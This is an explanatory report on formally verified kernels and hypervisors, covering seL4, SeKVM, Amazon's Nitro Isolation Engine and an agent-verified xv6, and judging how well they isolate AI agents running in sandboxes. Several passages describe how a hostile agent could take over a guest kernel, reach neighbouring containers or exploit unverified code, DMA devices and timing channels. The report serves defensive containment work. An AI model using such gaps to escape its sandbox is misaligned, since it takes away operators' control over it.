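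If someone left the ownership check out of `map`, the solver would produce a kernel state and arguments that trigger the error. Hyperkernel's verifier caught several missing checks of this kind during development. The general properties also exposed three errors that the specification and the code shared, so comparing the two would not have found them. Two of these errors let a program free a page while a table used by hardware devices still referred to it.

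Hyperkernel is severely restricted. It has no threads, shared pages or Unix file permissions, and it runs on one processor with interrupts disabled inside the kernel. The proof does not cover startup code, hand-written assembly or the compiled binary, and does not show that every process eventually gets to run.

Hyperkernel could still run xv6's shell and file system, as well as some unmodified Linux programs through an incomplete emulator. But Nelson and colleagues doubted that the method would scale if simply applied to an existing kernel. In 2018, a seL4 developer who had reviewed the paper wrote on the seL4 mailing list that the automation was impressive but Hyperkernel was a toy.

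Serval, a later framework from some of the same researchers, showed that the method could work on systems not designed for it. The user writes an interpreter for a processor's instructions, and Serval turns it into a verifier by running it on symbolic values. The verifier can check the final machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Nelson and colleagues adapted CertiKOS and Komodo in about four person-weeks each, reusing the original designs and specifications. Each proof ran in under eight minutes.

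The systems verified with Serval already had bounded interfaces. The researchers also had to tune the verifier by hand, because without their optimisations the refinement proofs had not finished after two hours. One problem was that the verifier could not always determine which instruction came next, and then had to evaluate every instruction in the program at each step. Serval does not support concurrent code.

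Serval also could not express CertiKOS's original noninterference theorem, which covers action sequences of any length. The researchers instead proved conditions on single steps, as in unwinding. One set of conditions exposed a leak that the original theorem allowed. CertiKOS numbered a process's children consecutively, so a new child could tell from its number how many children its parent had already created. In the adapted version, the parent chooses the child's number.

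Nelson and colleagues also used Serval to check parts of two Linux compilers for BPF, a language for small programs that run inside the kernel. They translated those parts by hand and found 15 errors that Linux's extensive test suite had missed.

### Bounded model checking

Push-button verification requires the kernel's operations to be bounded. Bounded model checking can handle code with unbounded loops, but it searches only up to a limit the user sets. Kani is a bounded model checker for Rust. The user writes a short program that leaves some inputs unspecified, calls the function being checked, and asserts what should be true afterwards.

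To check `map`, the user might set up two processes, four addresses and eight frames, assume the invariant, call `map` with arbitrary arguments, and assert the invariant again. Without the ownership check, the solver quickly finds a case in which one process maps the other's frame. With the check, `map` passes for every state and argument of this size, but the result does not formally cover a third process.

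Loops are a bigger problem. Suppose another function loops through a process's frames to free them, but mishandles the fifth. A search limited to four rounds of the loop will miss the error. If the tool can show that no execution exceeds the limit, the result is a proof for that configuration. Otherwise, the result shows only that no violation occurs within the limit.

Small limits are still useful for debugging. When Hyperkernel's verifier failed to produce a counterexample, its developers temporarily allowed only a few processes or pages. This gave them small counterexamples, which were enough to find and fix the errors.

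Concurrency multiplies the cases a checker must cover. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, so checkers for concurrent code often consider only a limited number of switches between threads. Bounded model checking suits individual functions better than whole kernels. Amazon, for example, has used the model checker Kani on parts of Firecracker.

### Checking the compiled binary

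A proof about source code applies to the compiled code only if the compiler translates the source correctly. If a faulty compiler dropped the ownership check, `map` would be insecure even though its C code was correct. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* cites a study that found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 C compilers.

One remedy is to use a compiler that has been proved correct, such as CompCert. Spinale (2025) explains in *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story* that seL4 does not use CompCert because it produces slower code than gcc, the standard compiler, and because its proofs use a different logic and mathematical model of C from seL4's. Translation validation instead checks the result of each compilation.

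Sewell and colleagues convert each C function, and the machine code that gcc produced from it, into the same simple language. An SMT solver then looks for inputs on which the two versions behave differently. If the compiler had dropped the ownership check from `map`, the solver would find A's request for B's frame, which the C code refuses and the machine code grants. If the check were missing from the C code, both versions would grant the request and the validation would succeed, so the method has to be combined with a proof about the C code.

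The tool unrolls short loops. For other loops, it searches for a relation between the variables of the two versions and proves by induction that each iteration preserves it. A separate checker examines whatever the search finds, so the proof doesn't depend on the search being correct.

At gcc's first optimisation level, the tool proved 234 of 260 pairs of functions in about an hour, with no failures. It could not process the other 26, mostly because they control hardware directly, which the source proof had also left out. At the second level, seL4's usual setting, it proved only 145 of 225 pairs, and most of the 18 outright failures came from the compiler's changes to loops. System calls are 15–20% slower at the first level. The researchers found no compiler errors that affected seL4.

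The proof is mostly automatic, but it needs a verified source program, and Sewell and colleagues made small changes to seL4's code to suit the tool. They also relied on the kernel running one operation at a time. The tool also needs ongoing maintenance. Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness* describes a later version for 64-bit RISC-V processors, but in September 2025 Spinale was still rebuilding the tool to keep up with changes in seL4 and gcc. The new version could check a proof but not yet search for one.

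| Method | Guarantee | Human effort | Where used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interactive refinement (Isabelle/HOL, Rocq) | The code matches its specification for all inputs | Specifications, invariants and most of the proof | seL4, CertiKOS |
| Separation logic (Iris) | The stated properties hold, including for concurrent threads | Specifications, ownership rules and much of the proof | A 300-line memory allocator |
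| SMT-based verifiers (Dafny, Verus) | The code meets its annotations for all inputs | Specifications, loop invariants and hints | Komodo, Atmosphere |
| Push-button verification | The code matches its specification, for bounded sequential operations | Specifications, invariants and often a redesigned interface | Hyperkernel, adapted CertiKOS |
| Bounded model checking (Kani) | No violation within the chosen limits | A short checking program and the limits | Parts of Firecracker, not a whole kernel |
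| Translation validation | The binary behaves as the source does | A source proof and small code changes | seL4 |

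## What has been proved about seL4?

Researchers have combined interactive refinement and translation validation to prove theorems about seL4 that connect a security policy to the kernel's machine code. The theorems that hold depend on the processor and on the features an operator enables. For the x86-64 processors common in servers, researchers have proved that the C code is functionally correct, but the security theorems do not apply.

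### A design that made proof feasible

Like other microkernels, seL4 leaves as much as it can to unprivileged processes, which keeps it to about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. Gernot Heiser, a co-author of the original proof, reports in *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics* (2026) that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size.

In seL4, every action on a kernel object requires a capability. The kernel in the `map` example compared the frame's owner with the calling process, whereas seL4 requires the caller to hold one capability to the frame and another to the page table. The kernel keeps capabilities in memory that no program can map, so programs cannot forge them. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), which describes a system for running agents on the kernel, explains that a program gains no authority from its identity. A verifier can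 therefore work out from the capabilities alone which programs may act on which objects.

seL4 also leaves memory management to the programs above it. The kernel allocates only its own fixed data and a stack of limited size. At startup it gives the first user process capabilities to all the remaining memory, and that process divides it among the others. If process A later needs a page table, it has to supply some of its own free memory and ask the kernel to convert it. The same applies to threads, message channels and the tables that hold capabilities.

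The kernel has no common memory pool like the one that let container A signal to container B. If A runs out of memory, only A's requests fail, and A cannot starve B by making the kernel use up memory. But if the first process serves both A and B from its own pool, A can again signal to B through that pool, which is outside the kernel and not covered by seL4's proofs.

### From a policy to machine code

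The security theorems hold only for systems that start in a suitable state. Integrity, for example, requires that compartments meant to be isolated have no write access to each other's memory. A developer describes the intended objects and capabilities in the capDL language, and an initialiser program creates them when the machine starts. The proof of system initialisation shows that the resulting state matches the description.

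Theorems about the abstract specification then establish integrity, availability and confidentiality. Each program's capabilities define its permissions. For memory, availability follows from the design above. The confidentiality theorem applies between the scheduler's domains, which are groups of threads with their own slices of processor time, but not between threads in the same domain.

Until 2026, developers had to compile a single timetable for these domains into the kernel. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification work, then added and verified a way to load timetables while the system runs. A machine can now use long time slices while its virtual machines start and shorter ones afterwards. Each timetable still fixes every domain's share of processor time in advance.

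The functional correctness proof means that these theorems also hold for the C code. It also rules out buffer overflows, null pointer dereferences and other common errors, because the specification contains no such behaviour.

The binary correctness proof then removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. gcc has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, many times more than seL4. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists a fix for one seL4 call that gcc 14.2 had miscompiled on RISC-V.

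When all these theorems hold for the same version of the kernel on the same processor, together they show that the initialiser sets up the capabilities the developer described, and that the machine code then permits only the changes and information flows that the policy allows. Without the binary proof, the guarantee covers only the C code. If the initialisation proof is missing, someone has to check by other means that the system starts in the right state.

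A separate analysis gives upper limits on how long kernel operations take, which systems with deadlines need. Researchers first did the analysis for a processor that is now mostly obsolete, and could not keep it current after Arm stopped publishing instruction timings. Heiser reports that they have since repeated it for open-source 64-bit RISC-V processors.

### The effort

The first proof of seL4's functional correctness was 200,000 lines long and covered 8,500 lines of C. It took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools, and was completed on 29 July 2009. The later confidentiality proof took far less work, partly because it could build on a finished specification and its invariants.

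The proofs are now well over a million lines long and cover several architectures. Heiser argues that the original work took no more effort than conventional engineering of high-assurance software, which yields no guarantee, but that only widely reused software can justify that effort. Verification still takes longer than writing the code, so seL4 runs on many more machines than the proofs cover. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether language models could do some of the proof work.

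### The position in late 2026

The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with Proofcraft's more recent announcements from the summer of 2026. MCS (mixed-criticality systems) is a version of seL4 for real-time use.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Security theorems | Binary correctness | Hosts virtual machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite board) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
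| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Announced in 2021, not on the Foundation's list | No |
| x86-64 | Yes | No | No | Only with unverified code |
| 64-bit RISC-V with MCS | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No | No |

Only the Sabre Lite configuration of seL4 has proofs of every theorem, including those about system initialisation. It uses a 32-bit processor design that few people would choose for a new server.

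The 64-bit Arm result matters more for sandboxes, because it is the first full set of security theorems for a configuration that can host virtual machines. Proofcraft finished functional correctness in 2024, integrity in 2025 and confidentiality on 21 August 2026, and has started on system initialisation. Barry (2026), who works at Proofcraft, explained in a conference talk why the security proofs needed new techniques. Part of a virtual processor's state, like part of the floating-point unit's, is held in physical registers and can remain there when the kernel switches to another program. The proof has to show that the next program can learn nothing from it.

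Sources disagree about whether binary correctness has been proved on RISC-V. Heiser (2021) announced the proof in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* still lists it alongside the one for 32-bit Arm, but the Foundation's list gives binary correctness only for the Sabre Lite. They probably disagree because the proof tool had fallen behind. Spinale named 64-bit Arm as a later goal for the tool. Anyone relying on a binary proof therefore needs to check that it covers their exact kernel version and compiler.

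Coverage also varies by board. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* reports that verification support is now available for all the Arm platforms seL4 runs on. The Foundation's *Supported platforms* lists a proof configuration for only one physical RISC-V board, the HiFive Unleashed.

Every proof assumes a single processor core. Lewis (2024) explains that the existing proof treats each call into the kernel as one uninterrupted step, although a call may pass through many of the kernel's 500 or more functions. That assumption fails on several cores because, as in the earlier example, a frame can change owner while `map` runs. A multicore version of seL4 exists, but nobody has verified it. Proofcraft is working instead on a multikernel, in which every core runs its own copy of seL4. Much of the single-core proof should still apply, since each copy handles one call at a time. The project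 is due to finish in the third quarter of 2028, according to the roadmap.

MCS lets an operator cap how much processor time a program can use, for example 2 microseconds in every 10. In March 2026 Heiser expected it to be verified in 2027, but Proofcraft finished proving functional correctness on RISC-V in June and is now adapting the proof to 64-bit Arm.

### The assumptions

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the theorems to apply to a real machine.

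The proofs do not cover seL4's assembly code. On Arm, this is about 340 lines that handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct control of the hardware. The proofs also begin after startup, so they leave out about 1,200 lines of boot code. More verification could close both gaps. Other research groups have verified assembly code, and seL4's developers once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct against an executable specification. Nobody has yet joined such results to the main proof, so seL4 relies on manual review for this code.

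A processor keeps copies of recently used data and address translations in caches, and the kernel has to update or discard these copies at the right moments. The proofs assume that it does so correctly and that cache management has no other effect on the kernel. In principle, a proof could replace this assumption too.

The proofs cover how the kernel uses page tables to separate programs, but the kernel's own memory accesses also go through page tables. The proofs assume that virtual memory behaves normally for the kernel, and justify this by showing that the kernel meets certain conditions. People chose those conditions, and Isabelle cannot check whether they missed any.

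Many devices, such as network cards, read and write memory directly, without going through the processor's page tables, so a wrongly programmed device can overwrite the kernel. The proofs therefore assume that no device has direct memory access, or that every device with it accesses only the memory it should. An operator can leave such devices out or verify the drivers that control them. Some processors have an IOMMU, a unit that translates and restricts the addresses a device can use, but none of the verified configurations covers it. A server needs fast disks and networking, so the assumption about direct memory access is hard to avoid on a sandbox host.

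The proofs also assume that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, which proofs about software cannot establish. A manufacturing fault, a cosmic ray or a memory chip that loses data under heavy access can cause any property proved about the kernel to fail on the real machine. Testing or verifying the processor reduces this risk, but some assumption about the physical world remains.

Unlike the other proofs, the confidentiality proof also requires the model to include every channel through which information can flow, but the seL4 Foundation says the model leaves out timing. Researchers are working on time protection, a set of mechanisms meant to close timing channels.

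The last assumptions concern the logic and the proof tools. These tools include two SMT solvers used in the binary proof, which offer less assurance than Isabelle. The Foundation considers errors in the logic or tools much less likely than errors in the assumptions about the machine.

Recent faults support that ranking. In July 2026 the seL4 Foundation fixed a flaw in cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm that could crash the whole system. The flaw was in every earlier version and affected the Sabre Lite configuration, the only one for which every theorem has been proved. The availability theorem remained true of the model, in which cache maintenance cannot affect the kernel. Systems built with two common frameworks, Microkit and CAmkES, did not give their components the capabilities needed to trigger the flaw.

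The same release fixed a bug in Arm's hypervisor mode, where the kernel did not switch a register properly between programs. This bug also affected verified configurations. The release also fixed a critical flaw in the x86-64 virtualisation code, which no proof covers. That flaw could give an attacker control of the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the next release, 17.0.0, again concentrated on unverified configurations and code outside the proofs' scope, and credits Anthropic with reporting a number of the problems.

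According to seL4's developers, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, or an integrity defect since they finished the integrity proof. That record excludes mistakes in the specification. During the same period, they found defects in every class of unverified code. This contrast is good evidence that the proofs work, because both kinds of code come from the same project and run in the same deployed systems.

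### Why sandboxes still use Linux

NIO, a Chinese carmaker, sells electric cars that run seL4, and engineers have used seL4 in drones for years. Developers of these machines choose the programs in advance and can write them for seL4. But an agent's sandbox has to run compilers, package managers and whatever else the agent installs, and nearly all of that software is written for Linux system calls.

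seL4 provides no file system, network protocols or device drivers, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Most successful deployments have needed help from its creators or from engineers who trained at their university. LionsOS, an open-source operating system built on seL4 at UNSW Sydney, supplies many of the missing parts. Its Ethernet driver for one chip has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux equivalent. Its developers expect to finish verifying it in 2027. However, LionsOS is for embedded systems, and developers fix its components and their connections before it starts. A sandbox platform creates and destroys compartments all day.

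The practical way to run Linux programs on seL4 is to put a whole Linux system in a virtual machine. Each virtual machine, or guest, has its own monitor, an unprivileged process that handles virtualisation, so a fault in a monitor exposes only that guest. seL4 confines the guest as a single compartment, but no proof covers the Linux kernel inside. An agent that takes over that kernel controls every process and file in the guest. An operator who relies on seL4's theorems to keep two agents apart must therefore give each agent its own guest and trust any driver processes the guests share.

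An operator who wants both Linux guests and all the security theorems currently has to use 64-bit Arm, with one core and without MCS. The confidentiality theorem also requires a fixed timetable, because lending one sandbox's unused processor time to another would reveal that the first was idle. Agents spend much of their time waiting for a model's next command, and their sandboxes' processor time is wasted during those waits. Linux can use all the cores and give idle time to whichever container needs it.

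At least one company is trying to remove some of these limits. Neutrality, which joined the seL4 Foundation in 2026, is extending seL4's proofs and hardware support for Atoll, a cloud platform meant to isolate customers' workloads on ordinary servers.

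## Have the hypervisors used in clouds been verified?

Nobody has verified all the code of a large cloud hypervisor. KVM, for example, is part of the Linux kernel, which has more than two million lines of code including KVM, whereas the first proof of seL4 covered 8,500. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (2021), Li, Li and colleagues report that others had verified about 20% of Microsoft's Hyper-V but had not proved any security property of the whole system.

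Researchers at Columbia University and engineers at Amazon moved the code that enforces isolation out of the hypervisor and into a small core with more privilege than everything else, then verified the core.

### A small core beneath the hypervisor

A conventional hypervisor both manages how virtual machines share a computer and isolates them from each other. Management takes a lot of code, for scheduling, starting and moving virtual machines and for emulating devices, while isolation takes much less. In the split design, the large part still handles management, but it must request any operation that affects a virtual machine's memory or registers from the core. The core checks each request and rejects those that would break isolation.

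Verifiers can then treat the large part as an attacker. They prove that the core preserves isolation whatever requests it receives, so the proof holds even if the large part is buggy or controlled by a hostile guest. This works only if the large part has no way to reach a guest's memory except through the core. Arm processors help by providing a privilege level for hypervisors above the one for ordinary kernels. The core runs at the higher level, and the rest of the hypervisor runs at the lower one.

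### How second-stage translation confines a virtual machine

The core's main tool is the second-stage page tables, which determine what memory a virtual machine can reach. Suppose a program in virtual machine A reads from an address. The guest kernel's page tables translate the address to page 5 of what the guest treats as physical memory. The processor then looks up page 5 in A's second-stage table and finds frame 70 of the computer's real memory. In virtual machine B, page 5 might lead to frame 90.

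A hostile kernel in A can write any page number into its own tables, but the processor still looks up that number in A's second-stage table. A can therefore reach frame 90 only if that second-stage table has an entry for the frame. The invariant, which is close to the one for `map`, is that every entry points to a frame that the virtual machine owns or that the frame's owner has agreed to share.

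Suppose A now uses page 6, which has no entry yet. The processor stops the guest and switches to the core, which passes the fault to the hypervisor. The hypervisor chooses a free frame, say 71, and requests that the core map it. The core checks that frame 71 has no other owner, records A as its owner and writes the entry. If the hypervisor requests frame 90 instead, the core rejects the request because B owns that frame. When A later gives up frame 71, the core must erase its contents before another virtual machine can use it.

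The core also has to stop the hypervisor from accessing frame 90. It can do this by running the hypervisor behind another second-stage table that has no entries for the guests' private memory. Guest data can also leak through the processor's registers when the computer switches between virtual machines, and through devices that access memory directly, so the core has to control both.

### SeKVM

Li and colleagues applied this design to KVM on Arm processors to produce SeKVM. Its core, KCore, has about 3,400 lines of C and 400 of assembly, and uses a cryptographic library that others had already verified. The rest of KVM and the entire host Linux kernel make up an untrusted part called KServ.

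The researchers used Rocq to prove that KCore refines its specification, and then proved noninterference for the specification. The theorems show that each virtual machine's private data stay confidential and intact even if an attacker controls KServ, every other virtual machine and devices that can write to memory. The proof took two person-years and, unlike seL4's, covers machines with several processors. The researchers found most of the bugs during the noninterference proofs, because the code matched its specification but the specification was insecure.

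With several processors, an ordinary refinement proof can miss a leak. Suppose the core is supposed to map frame 71 for A. Its code takes a lock, writes frame 90 into A's table by mistake, corrects the entry to 71 and releases the lock. The lock stops other code in the core from accessing the table, but it doesn't stop the hardware that translates addresses. If A is also running on another processor, it can use the entry between the two writes to read B's data in frame 90.

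The table ends up correct, so this code would pass a proof that compares only the final states. Li and colleagues found this weakness in earlier refinement techniques. Their own technique records every update to shared data that another processor could observe, so the record includes the mistaken write and the proof fails.

The researchers also had to allow for data that virtual machines release on purpose. A guest that uses a disk or network through KServ has to send it data, which strict noninterference forbids. In the specification, they replaced each released value with an arbitrary number that does not depend on the guest's secrets. They then proved that no information leaks unintentionally. The replacement is reasonable if the guest encrypts what it sends, but the theorem does not protect a guest that sends its secrets unencrypted.

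SeKVM took 17–28% longer than KVM on the simplest hypervisor operations. The slowdown was smaller in realistic tests, which included compiling Linux and running web servers and databases. In most of them, SeKVM performed about as well as KVM and within 10% of the same hardware without virtualization. It did worst at sending large amounts of data over a network, because the guest had to call KCore to give KServ access to each packet.

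Li and colleagues assume that the compiler and their model of the processor are correct, and they exclude side channels. For an AI sandbox, a more important limit is that the theorems cover the data in virtual machines but not the host's Linux kernel. A hostile agent that exploits a flaw in KServ can take over that kernel, along with the host's files and network connections, without violating any theorem. An operator would have to keep anything valuable in a separate virtual machine.

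Android's protected KVM (pKVM) uses a similar split on phones. By 2025, researchers had verified the memory allocator in its core and written an executable specification to test the core's operations against. They had not published a proof of isolation for the whole core.

### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual machines through a service named EC2, and its Nitro Hypervisor has isolated them from one another since 2017. The Amazon Science article *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that this hypervisor also contains device drivers, business logic and AWS-specific features, and that its developers did not design it for verification. Amazon therefore wrote a new core, the Nitro Isolation Engine, to run beneath it.

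The Nitro Hypervisor still creates, schedules and moves virtual machines, but it can no longer access their contents directly. It has to make a hypercall, the hypervisor equivalent of a system call, and the engine checks the request before acting. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that every access to a virtual machine's memory, registers and devices goes through the engine.

Amazon announced the engine in December 2025 and made it generally available in June 2026 with the first instances to use Graviton5, a 192-core Arm processor that Amazon designed. The engine is always on for Graviton5 customers.

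To make verification easier, Amazon's engineers wrote the engine in μRust, a subset of Rust that leaves out features that are hard to reason about, such as function calls whose target is chosen at run time. They defined the meaning of μRust in Isabelle/HOL and gave each function a contract, a Hoare triple with assertions written in separation logic.

To prove a contract, the verifier works backwards through the function from the required result. For each operation, it calculates the least restrictive condition under which the operation gives that result. For x + y, the condition is that the sum is not too large to store. It then proves that the contract's precondition guarantees the condition calculated for the whole function.

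In one of Amazon Science's examples, a virtual processor sends the engine a request to turn it on when it is already running. The contract requires the engine to return the error code AlreadyOn and leave everything else in the system unchanged. The formal version is much longer than this description, partly because it includes the checks that the request has already passed.

Several cores can run the engine's code at once, so it needs locks. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, reports that Amazon used Iris and Verus to prove that the locks are correct, as are the barriers that make cores wait for one another. Amazon also tests the engine and checks it with Kani.

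### Three classes of theorem

Amazon has proved three classes of theorem about the engine:

- Functional correctness: each verified operation does what its contract requires. The contracts also require every operation to finish without a runtime error, and the proofs rule out memory errors such as buffer overflows.
- Confidentiality: if two states of the machine look the same to an observer, they still look the same after any step, except for information that a guest may release.
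- Integrity: an operation on one virtual machine does not change the private state of another.

The confidentiality theorem resembles step consistency, one of the unwinding conditions. It also rules out indirect leaks. In Amazon Science's example of such a leak, a program sets a public register to 1 only if a private register holds a certain value, so an observer who reads the public register may learn something about the private one.

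Amazon's engineers proved confidentiality and integrity for a simplified specification in which each hypercall is one step. A refinement proof connects this specification to the contracts. The page-table example from SeKVM shows that such a specification may hide a leak if another processor can use a table halfway through an update. Amazon Science left its explanation of concurrent code to a later post. An outside reviewer should closely check how the proof handles concurrent code.

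None of the three classes covers availability. The Nitro Hypervisor still schedules virtual machines, so a fault in it could deprive a virtual machine of processor time without violating any of the theorems.

### How much of the engine the proofs cover

Amazon's accounts seem to conflict on this. In December 2025, Mulligan gave the size of the models and proofs as about 260,000 lines, and wrote that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026), in the abstract of a conference talk, give about 330,000 lines and also use the phrase "all operations". But they go on to list what the proofs cover so far, and the list is narrower:

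| Part of the engine | Coverage in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Core hypercalls for managing virtual machines | Verified |
| Power management for guests | Verified |
| Utility hypercalls | Various ones verified |
| Handling of aborts, which are exceptions such as failed memory accesses | Partly verified |
| Management of PCI devices, such as network cards | Still to come |
| The virtual interrupt controller, which delivers device signals to guests | Still to come |

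Saidi's account from June 2026 agrees with the list that the verification covers only the hypercalls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. So "all operations" probably means all those that Amazon had specified and verified, which are fewer than the engine performs. The extra 70,000 lines do not show how much the coverage grew, since a proof can also get longer when someone strengthens a theorem or changes the code.

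The unverified parts matter for isolation. A mistake in managing a PCI device that has direct memory access could expose a guest's data. Unverified code in the engine could also break an invariant that the verified operations rely on, just as a bug in the call that frees frames could undermine a correct `map`. Saidi claims isolation only for "any sequence of events covered by the verification". For other sequences, customers have to rely on Amazon's testing and code review.

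### Assumptions and outside inspection

Amazon sets out its assumptions in a white paper on the engine. Two of them, according to Saidi, are that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. A proof like seL4's binary correctness proof could remove the need to trust the compiler. The hardware assumption is harder to avoid, as it is for seL4. According to *Isabelle/HOL*, a post about the proof assistant, Amazon also generated programs from its specifications and used them for conformance testing, which checks whether a system meets its specification.

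Outsiders cannot yet inspect the whole proof. In June 2026, Saidi wrote that Amazon planned to make the source code and proofs available to third parties for independent review, but there is no public sign that it has. In *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Wilson (2026) lists the white paper as open for public review and cites an independent assessment of the Nitro System that the security company NCC Group made in 2023, before Amazon announced the engine.

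Amazon has published AutoCorrode, the library it used for reasoning about Rust, and a tutorial at PLDI 2026, a programming-languages conference, included exercises taken from the engine's proof. Researchers can use these to judge the method, but not to judge whether the engine's specification omits something important or whether the policy permits too many flows of information.

Reviewers with access to the proof could easily rerun it. Isabelle checked a version with a quarter of a million lines in half an hour on an ordinary laptop. Because Isabelle would check the individual steps, reviewers could spend their time on the specification, the assumptions and the unverified code. Until the proof is available, customers have to rely on Amazon's account of what it has proved.

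### Confidential virtual machines

Customers who use SeKVM or the Isolation Engine still have to trust the provider's core. A confidential virtual machine is designed to protect its data even from the provider's hypervisor, using a processor that encrypts the machine's memory. But it then needs another source for some of the security services that the hypervisor used to provide.

*VeriSMo* (Zhou, Anjali and colleagues, 2024) verified a module that supplies such services on AMD processors. The module runs inside the virtual machine, with more privilege than the guest's operating system. It can, for example, hold encryption keys and prevent changes to the guest kernel's code.

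The proof has to allow for a hostile hypervisor that can interrupt the module and change the state of the hardware at any time. Zhou and colleagues therefore divided the proof into two layers. In one, they modelled the hardware and the hypervisor, and proved that the virtual machine's data stay confidential and intact if the module meets certain conditions whenever it uses the hardware. In the other, they used Verus to prove that the module's Rust code meets those conditions. Verus checks the module in about six minutes on a 32-core machine. Zhou and colleagues also found a requirement for confidentiality that AMD had overlooked in its own security module.

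A confidential virtual machine protects a guest from its host, whereas an AI sandbox mainly has to protect the host and other guests from the agent. VeriSMo still helps somewhat with this, because it does not trust the guest's operating system. An agent that took over the guest's kernel could not read the encryption key that VeriSMo derives for the guest, but it could still use VeriSMo to encrypt or decrypt data with that key.

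### What an AI sandbox gains

The Isolation Engine's proofs concern the separation between virtual machines on Graviton5 servers. If an operator gives each agent its own Graviton5 instance, the proofs apply to the boundary between agents, except for operations that Amazon has not yet verified. They do not apply to EC2 instances with Intel, AMD or older Graviton processors.

The proofs also do not cover containers inside an instance. If an operator runs 50 agents in 50 containers on one instance, the engine treats them as a single guest, as seL4 would, and an agent that takes over the guest's kernel can reach the other 49. Nor do the proofs cover smaller virtual machines that the operator creates inside the instance with its own copy of KVM, because the engine does not enforce the boundaries between them.

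In November 2026, Amazon introduced Nitro Sandboxes, which could make it practical to put a Nitro boundary around each agent. They give each container workload its own small virtual machine and kernel. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security*, lists AI agents that run generated code as an intended use. The customer's main instance starts the sandboxes, but they run beside it instead of inside it, and the Nitro Hypervisor separates them. Amazon charges nothing extra for the sandboxes. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) reports limits, including no direct access to graphics processors and at most five sandboxes per virtual processor.

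On Graviton5 machines, the Isolation Engine presumably enforces the boundary around each sandbox. But the main instance supplies each sandbox's memory, processor time and devices, so the proofs would cover the new service only if they also covered the operations that hand over these resources and take them back.

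## Can AI agents verify an existing Unix-like kernel?

Agents have verified xv6, the teaching kernel that Hyperkernel's developers had to redesign before they could verify it. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports that the work took 102 days from first idea to finished theorem. The two MIT researchers directed many instances of Claude Code at once. They released a first version in September 2026 and a stronger one in October.

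The proof shows that no program can corrupt the kernel, but it does not rule out one program obtaining another's secrets.

### An ordinary kernel, verified as a binary

xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. It provides processes, pipes and a file system that recovers from power failures. It runs on several processor cores, and an interrupt can suspend it halfway through a system call and let it resume on another core. The seL4 and Hyperkernel proofs avoid most of this concurrency.

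Kaashoek and Zeldovich fixed bugs in xv6, removed a debugging feature and made a few other small changes, but otherwise they fitted the proof to the existing code. For example, xv6 counts the references to each open file without checking for overflow. They proved that the processes have too few file descriptors in total to overflow the count, rather than adding a check.

The theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V computer. RISC-V International, which maintains the processor standard, supplies the processor model, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich added shared memory, devices and power failures. Nobody has to trust the compiler, because the proof starts from the compiler's output. In one function, gcc had replaced a division by 360 with a shift and a multiplication by a large constant, and an agent had to prove that this always gives the right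 answer. The proof also covers startup code and assembly, which seL4's proofs leave out.

Few people would want to maintain such a proof by hand, because any change to the source moves addresses throughout the binary and breaks every proof that mentions them. The researchers updated the proof 26 times for new versions of xv6. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took about 12 hours because that change also altered a specification.

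The proof uses concurrent separation logic, extended from memory to registers, page tables and devices, so agents could verify one function at a time. The final theorem defines what may appear on the console. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only `hello world` or one of several listed errors. This holds for every possible interleaving of the cores' steps. To prove it, the agents verified the kernel and seven user programs, including the shell.

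### Why arbitrary user code cannot corrupt the kernel

A sandbox runs unverified programs, so the part of the proof that matters most for sandboxes is a theorem about arbitrary user code, which takes about 41,000 lines of Rocq.

A Hoare triple describes what holds when a piece of code finishes, but a processor keeps executing instructions until the power goes off. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore prove that the processor can safely keep running from a given state. "Safely" means that every later step follows the hardware model, preserves all the invariants and avoids any behaviour the model leaves undefined.

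While a user program runs, the following invariant holds:

- Privilege level: the processor is in its unprivileged mode. The program's registers, including the one that selects the next instruction, may hold anything. A few status bits, which user code cannot change, make the processor treat every load and store as a user access.
- Page table: the proof owns the register that points to the process's page table, the memory that holds the table, and every byte that the table lets the process reach. Those bytes may have any values. Under separation logic each byte has only one owner, so none of them can belong to the kernel.
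- Trap settings: a trap is a switch from the program to privileged code, which a system call, an error or an interrupt can cause. The settings send every trap that can occur during user execution to one address, where the kernel's handler starts.

The proof then uses induction over processor cycles. In each cycle, the processor checks for interrupts, fetches bytes through the page table, decodes them as an instruction and executes it. The proof covers every possible result of each stage.

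If the instruction adds two numbers, it changes a register, and the invariant still holds because the registers may contain anything. If it stores a value at an address the process may write to, it changes a byte that may have any value, so the invariant still holds. If the process has no access to the address, the processor traps. It also traps if the program tries to change the page-table register, which requires more privilege, or if the bytes do not encode a valid instruction.

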